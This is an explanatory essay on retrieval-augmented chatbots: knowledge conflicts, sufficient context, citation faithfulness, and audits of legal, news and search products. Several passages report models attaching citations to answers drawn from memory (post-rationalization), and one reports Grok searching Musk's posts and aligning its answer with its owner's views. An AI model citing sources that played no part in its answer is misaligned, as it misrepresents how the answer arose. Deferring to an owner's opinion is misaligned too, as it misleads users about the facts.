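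A model's memory can also influence its answers in less visible ways. *MemoReason* (2026) tested how well models reason about a supplied text when invented names replace familiar ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented names rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly fictitious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. If the text alone controlled the answers, changing the names should not affect accuracy. The partial recovery suggests that a mixture is hardest, because statements about the remaining familiar names can conflict with what the model has stored about them.

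### When the document does not contain the answer

In these experiments, the passage always contained an answer. A real search often returns text that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text includes the fact that he took the train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so last year's refund page is sufficient for the customer's question.

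A program can apply the definition of sufficient context while a chatbot is in use, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort three sets of test questions by whether their context was sufficient. In one set, more than half the questions came with insufficient context, even though the passages were a fixed part of the test.

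Ideally, a model would answer when the retrieved documents contain enough information or when it can answer correctly without them, and abstain otherwise. The models of 2024 fell far short of this. They abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop was desirable, because the documents made many questions answerable. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions for which the documents did not contain enough information.

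A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the best models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had the answer stored. In other cases, the passage supplied one missing link, or the question had only two possible answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence, and had the system abstain when the two together predicted an error. In the best cases, this raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points.

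A passage can also be true and still answer the wrong question. The shop's chatbot might retrieve the refund period for furniture, or for the shop's branches abroad. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions to compare such passages with false ones. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, one passage correctly gives the figure for 2016 and another falsely gives that same figure for 2015, so both point to the same wrong option.

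The table shows how often six open models switched to the wrong option on questions that each model got right without any passage.

| Passages supplied | True, but about another case | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading passage and the correct one | 0.9% | 21.0% |

Adding the correct passage therefore removes almost all the effect of a true but irrelevant one. It works less well against a false passage, and the result then depends heavily on their order. The models chose the wrong option 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first. Swapping the passages does not change the facts, so this part of the models' behaviour is unrelated to truth.

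Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the true but irrelevant passage applied to the question. The models correctly said it did not in only 62.4% of cases, even though the passage stated which year or place it was about. In those cases, they still chose the wrong option for the question itself 20.3% of the time. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, mostly because they abstained more, but it lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was there. The models had to reply with a single letter, and step-by-step reasoning was switched off where a model offered it. A model that writes out what a passage is about before answering may do better.

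### Where citations come from

A citation appears to show where a statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks through the passages and cites one that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this process post-rationalization, and its output looks the same as if the model had used the passage.

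The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model specially trained for retrieval. They took a few words that the model had cited in its first answer, appended them to a different document, and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but had gone uncited the first time, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

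Those counts need a control, so Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and compared each result with what happens when no words are added. If the first answer already cited a passage for another sentence, that passage will appear among the citations again whatever anyone appends to it, so a high raw count in that condition may simply reflect how the researchers chose the passage. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, so the result can stand. In that condition, the untrained model moved its citation to the altered passage in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

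In one of their cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. The researchers then pasted the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

This shows that a few shared words can lead the model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because the cartoon passage now contained part of the answer and the model may have used it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words do not change how the model arrives at its answer.

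Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. The agents moved their citations about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more. Training for correct answers therefore produced no detectable improvement in honest citation, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven points. This is to be expected, because the reward for the final answer is the same whichever passage the model cites.

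The edited dates give clearer evidence, because a model that repeats the old date cannot have taken it from the passages. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as answers that did use the passages. One model, given passages that dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, correctly answered 1037 but cited two of those passages. Abbas and colleagues also describe *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of one 8-billion-parameter model, which found that the model produced its citations by shallow rules running alongside the process that produced the answer.

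Support checkers, the filters that test whether a document backs up an answer, did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. None of the passages the 7-billion-parameter model cited for its answers from memory contained the date in the answer, so a working checker should have flagged those answers. The small checkers used in the test apparently failed to detect that the dates differed. Abbas and colleagues attribute the result to the model picking a passage that agrees with what it has already written from memory. That is a good explanation for ordinary documents, where such agreement would defeat even a perfect checker, but it doesn't fit their test, because the edit had removed the agreement.

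### Is the database only more text to continue from?

Hicks and colleagues argued that a model treats the result of a database query as more text to build on, and uses it to sound convincing rather than to pass on information. The first claim accurately describes the fourth step of retrieval, but the experiments are evidence against the second. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the first iPhone in the passages, a model answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. A system that used documents only to sound convincing would have kept 2007. The model followed the document even though this made its answer less plausible, which was the usual result in these experiments.

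For short facts, then, these systems' answers depend on the content of the documents, not just on what such answers usually look like. Reynolds would count this as a live route, because changing a record can change an answer the same day.

The sceptics have a stronger case on citations. When a model answers from memory and then attaches a reference, the reference makes the answer more convincing even though it played no part in producing it. A reader who checks the reference may still find support for the statement, which is useful, but she won't learn how the system arrived at it.

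The iPhone example is a problem for both sides. Anyone who cared when Apple released it would have questioned the date 1967, and the model did not. Its answer followed the passage, which no longer matched the fact. A retrieved answer follows the facts only if the page follows the facts and the answer follows the page. If a shop's pages are right 95% of the time and its chatbot reports them correctly 98% of the time, the chatbot will give the right figure by this route about 93% of the time, and work on the model can raise only the 98%.

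### When should a model overrule a document?

A model that always follows the retrieved document repeats any errors in it. It needs evidence from another source to justify overriding the document.

How much a model gains by overruling retrieved documents depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose a document and the model's memory disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. One policy always follows the document. Another overrules 60% of the wrong documents, but also 10% of the right ones. If half of the documents are wrong, the first policy gives 50 right answers and the second gives 75. If only five are wrong, the first gives 95 and the second averages 88.5. The second policy is better only if more than one document in seven is wrong.

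The experiments contain far more false passages than a well-kept database would, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. A model that scores badly there because it follows retrieved passages too readily might be the best choice for a shop that keeps its refund page up to date.

The most obvious reason to overrule a document is the model's confidence in its own answer. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They ranked the probability of the model's answer without the passage against those of other answers given without it, did the same for its answer with the passage, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a mixture that weighted the two kinds of conflict equally. GPT-4o wrongly followed the passage in 11% of these conflicts, down from 30%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2%.

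Confidence is a poor guide when a fact has changed. The shop's chatbot could still give "30 days" with high confidence. Retrieval is added mainly to handle changed facts, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that documents were least likely to change models' answers on facts that change over time or that people dispute.

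A model could also reject a retrieved figure because it is implausible, which would rule out 300 mg of olanzapine but not 45 mg. This would not help with the refund period, since 14 and 30 days are both ordinary. A second document could help if somebody maintains it separately and the model weighs the two on their merits. The effect of document order in MisleadQA suggests that smaller models do not reliably weigh documents this way, at least when they have to answer immediately.

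The company's instructions often determine how much a retrieved document controls the answer. The five models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a false sentence almost every time when they were instructed to answer only from the document. They did so between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when they were instructed to use their own knowledge. Neither instruction gives the model any information about whether the document is right.

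A person who finds a suspicious figure in a reliable source can also report it and mention the doubt. The largest model tested by Abbas and colleagues did this in about a quarter of all cases, while the smaller ones almost never did. When its passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* ended, it repeated that date and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It expressed doubt more often when the false dates were further from the truth, but sometimes did so even when they were only a few years off.

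The shop's chatbot could likewise give the 14 days on the page and add that it had learned a different figure. The warning would be useful if the page were wrong. But if the shop had changed its policy, the warning would cast doubt on a correct answer every time a customer asked, until someone at the shop confirmed the new figure and told the system to stop.

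## How do retrieval products err in use?

In the experiments with altered passages, the researchers chose the document and knew what was wrong with it. A commercial product must find its own documents, and its customers usually don't know whether it found the right ones. Auditors test these products by asking questions they can answer themselves, then checking the answers and the sources.

### Legal research tools

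Companies have made unusually strong promises about their legal research tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products from these companies on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not choose ones they had already seen the products get wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, others concerned recent changes in the law or disagreements between courts, and 22 contained a false premise.

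The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. This standard is stricter than a support checker's test, because an answer that accurately repeats the law of the wrong state counts as a hallucination.

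| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

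Magesh and colleagues also put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents, and it hallucinated more often than the three products did. But part of the products' advantage came from answering fewer questions. Among direct answers, those from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Excluding the incomplete answers in the table, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Practical Law. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

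Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims, so these figures don't estimate how often lawyers get a false answer in everyday work. The products have also changed since 2024. The closest newer comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested three other legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. On the questions they answered, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%.

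This comparison is between two kinds of retrieval, since ChatGPT could search the web and the legal products mostly search their own databases. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources but were no more accurate. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that required the latest guidance. The four products scored 74% to 78% overall. Lawyers who worked without generative AI scored 69%, although they may have lost points for giving shorter answers.

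These scores don't show how much legal tools have improved since 2024, because the questions and the grading were different. The sample may also be favourable, since Vals AI let companies withdraw their products before publication and at least one participant is its customer.

Lawyers continue to file false claims produced by AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The number of cases depends on how many lawyers use these tools and how often courts notice, so it can rise even if the tools become more accurate.

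### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited the assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Journalists graded nearly 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact.

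The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers it assessed. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 45% is not the share of false answers, because a statement can be true even if its attribution is wrong.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%. According to ASIS International, the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the audit and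 presented similar results in January 2026.

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested a simpler task, finding the right document. Researchers at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Fortune (2025) noted that the tools also rarely indicated uncertainty.

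Companies have replaced those models, but links were still unreliable in a later, smaller test. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's most important news in Québec. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links they supplied led to an actual article. Of those articles, 142 fully supported the chatbot's summary, or about one in six of all the links.

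Audits from 2026 give quite different impressions of accuracy, partly because they use different questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. When a false claim is spreading, many pages repeat it, and a search can easily find those pages.

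The British fact-checking charity Full Fact got better results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which it asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many questions were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old rules or figures as current, and some presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

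Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. Checking facts alone can miss these failures.

### Search summaries

AI Overviews are the summaries Google displays above its search results. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test them on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used to study guessing. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 produced the summaries, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

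On the same set of questions, Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was right 71% of the time without search. Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* also mentions an internal Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. Search therefore seems to have corrected roughly two-thirds of the errors. The comparison is inexact because the tests used different graders and Google may use another version of Gemini 3 for its summaries.

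Oumi also checked whether the pages cited in each overview supported what it stated. It found that 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. So about 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support, and 9% gave a wrong answer. A filter that blocked every overview with an unsupported claim would remove that 52%. Removing some of them might be right, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question, and the unsupported claims could be false.

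The newer summaries were more accurate but harder to check. According to The Decoder, the cited pages did not support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. Perhaps Gemini 3 adds more from its training, but Oumi couldn't see what text Google had given the model. Oumi compared each summary only with the linked passages, so some "unsupported" claims may have come from elsewhere on the same page.

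In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objected that Oumi's study used one AI to grade another, that its benchmark was full of errors, and that people don't search for such questions. The objection to AI grading is reasonable, especially since language models share mistakes. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, checked its graders by hand, but only on a small sample. In response to the objection about errors, Oumi said that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three points on Google's own corrected version of the questions. This is evidence for the study's accuracy figure, but not for its figures on whether the cited sources support the answers.

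### Where the error enters

A wrong answer can enter a retrieval product at four points. A support checker can help with only some of these errors.

| Source of the error | Example | Could a support checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search fetches the wrong document | A source on "moral turpitude" for a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" | Often not, because the answer may follow the document faithfully |
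| The model misreads the right document | A defendant's promise reported as the court's decision | Yes, if the checker reads more carefully than the model did |
| The model adds a claim | A debate about road safety that no article mentions | Yes |
| The document is false, satirical or out of date | A description of a legal test that the Supreme Court has since abolished | No |

Retrieval products sometimes fetch the wrong document. Lexis+ AI made the mistake about moral turpitude because the two terms sound alike despite their different meanings. In another of Magesh and colleagues' questions, an airline wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, and Ask Practical Law AI fetched documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Finding the right document required first identifying the question as one about negligence, which is some of the legal reasoning that the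 document was supposed to support.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, show how much the search matters by changing it without changing the model. They built eight systems in the laboratory and tested them on 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law. With a search that matches words, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. With a search that compares meanings through embeddings, 36% did. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with 31% for matching words and 20% for comparing meanings, so neither search is better for every model. (A second set of questions, on civil law, is harder to interpret. For the best system, the paper lists more answers with contradicted claims than with errors of any kind, although its definitions make the first a subset of the second.)

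Westlaw's tool misread a case about the online game Second Life. The game's maker had announced that it would recognise players' rights to their digital creations, and the tool presented this as the court's ruling. A checker based on entailment could detect the error, but one based on similarity would probably pass the answer because it changes little except who made the statement.

After searchers found a missing toddler alive in June 2025, Grok generated the claim that her mother had abandoned her by a highway in eastern Ontario to go on holiday. Roy found no report of this. A checker with access to the articles should easily detect such an invention.

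A retrieval product can give an answer that agrees with its source but is wrong because the source is out of date. When asked about the constitutional test for abortion laws, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard and cited a real case that describes it. No court had overturned that case, but in 2022 the Supreme Court had overruled the older decision that the standard came from.

An auditor who sees only the finished answer can't always tell what caused an error. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Copilot and Google's summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The products may have found an old page, or the model may have repeated an old figure from memory. The legal products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could better judge what caused the products' errors.

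| Contributing cause, as a share of each product's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Use of a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. A good support checker would probably have helped Westlaw's tool more than Lexis+ AI, because Westlaw's errors more often came after the search had found something useful. The products rarely agreed with mistaken users, and they did best on questions with a false premise.

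To catch a bad document, a filter needs information about the document in addition to its text. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source has authority for that claim, given the date, the jurisdiction and the source's current status. A program can check some of this if somebody keeps the records. Westlaw already puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law.

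Filtering citations can also make an error harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the filter kept the false statement but removed the citation that would have alerted a lawyer to it.

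### Jokes as advice

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, users shared summaries that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit. The rock advice came from a satirical article in The Onion that a geology software company had republished on its website.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a blog post at the end of the month that AI Overviews generally didn't make things up the way other language models might. She said the errors usually came from misunderstanding a query or the language of a page, or from a lack of good pages on the subject. For example, hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so the search found little besides the joke.

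Her explanation fits the two famous examples, in which the system failed to recognise a joke. A support checker would have passed both summaries because the pages did contain the advice. People would reject the advice because they know what glue and rocks are. The model had presumably learned that too, but the system used the page anyway, much as the models in the document experiments repeated that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

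Google responded mainly by improving its detection of nonsensical questions that should not receive a summary, and by limiting which pages a summary can use. It limited the use of satire, and restricted the use of posts by ordinary users where they could produce misleading advice. The limits on sources address the document itself, which a support checker cannot do. But they are hard to apply. A filter that blocked The Onion's website would still have admitted the copy of the rocks article on the software company's website.

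The summaries have continued to draw on weak sources. Their sources range from trustworthy sites to Facebook posts, according to the New York Times report on Oumi's analysis, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*. Google has removed some health summaries after an investigation found dangerous flaws, according to an item in Feedbagel's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale*.

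### The owner's opinion as a source

In July 2025, shortly after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that the chatbot looked up Musk's opinions before answering some disputed questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The record of its work showed that it searched X, the social network Musk owns, for his posts about the conflict before answering "Israel".

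Willison found nothing in Grok's hidden instructions that told it to look up Musk's views, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. A few days later, xAI said that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model's reasoning output stated that an AI has no opinions, but that a product of xAI should find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. The company said it had changed Grok's instructions to prevent this.

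As far as the displayed record shows, retrieval worked as designed. The model wrote a sensible query, the search found real posts, and the answer matched what the model had searched for. A support checker given the same posts would have had no grounds to flag the answer.

Willison had asked for an opinion, so the answer was not simply false either. But if a system relies on Musk's posts for factual questions too, its answers will be right only when he is. In Nozick's terms, they would track Musk's beliefs, and the facts only as far as his beliefs do. Retrieval could have made the answers here depend on the owner's beliefs, much as approval training can make a model's answers depend on the user's.

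The record shows that Grok searched for Musk's posts, but not how much they influenced its answer. Measuring that would require repeating the experiments with edited documents, replacing Musk's posts with ones that take the opposite view. The clearest test would use a factual question, such as how much money a tax raised last year, and include the official figure in the search results. If the answer changed with the posts while the official figure stayed the same, Grok's answer would depend on Musk's opinion of the tax.
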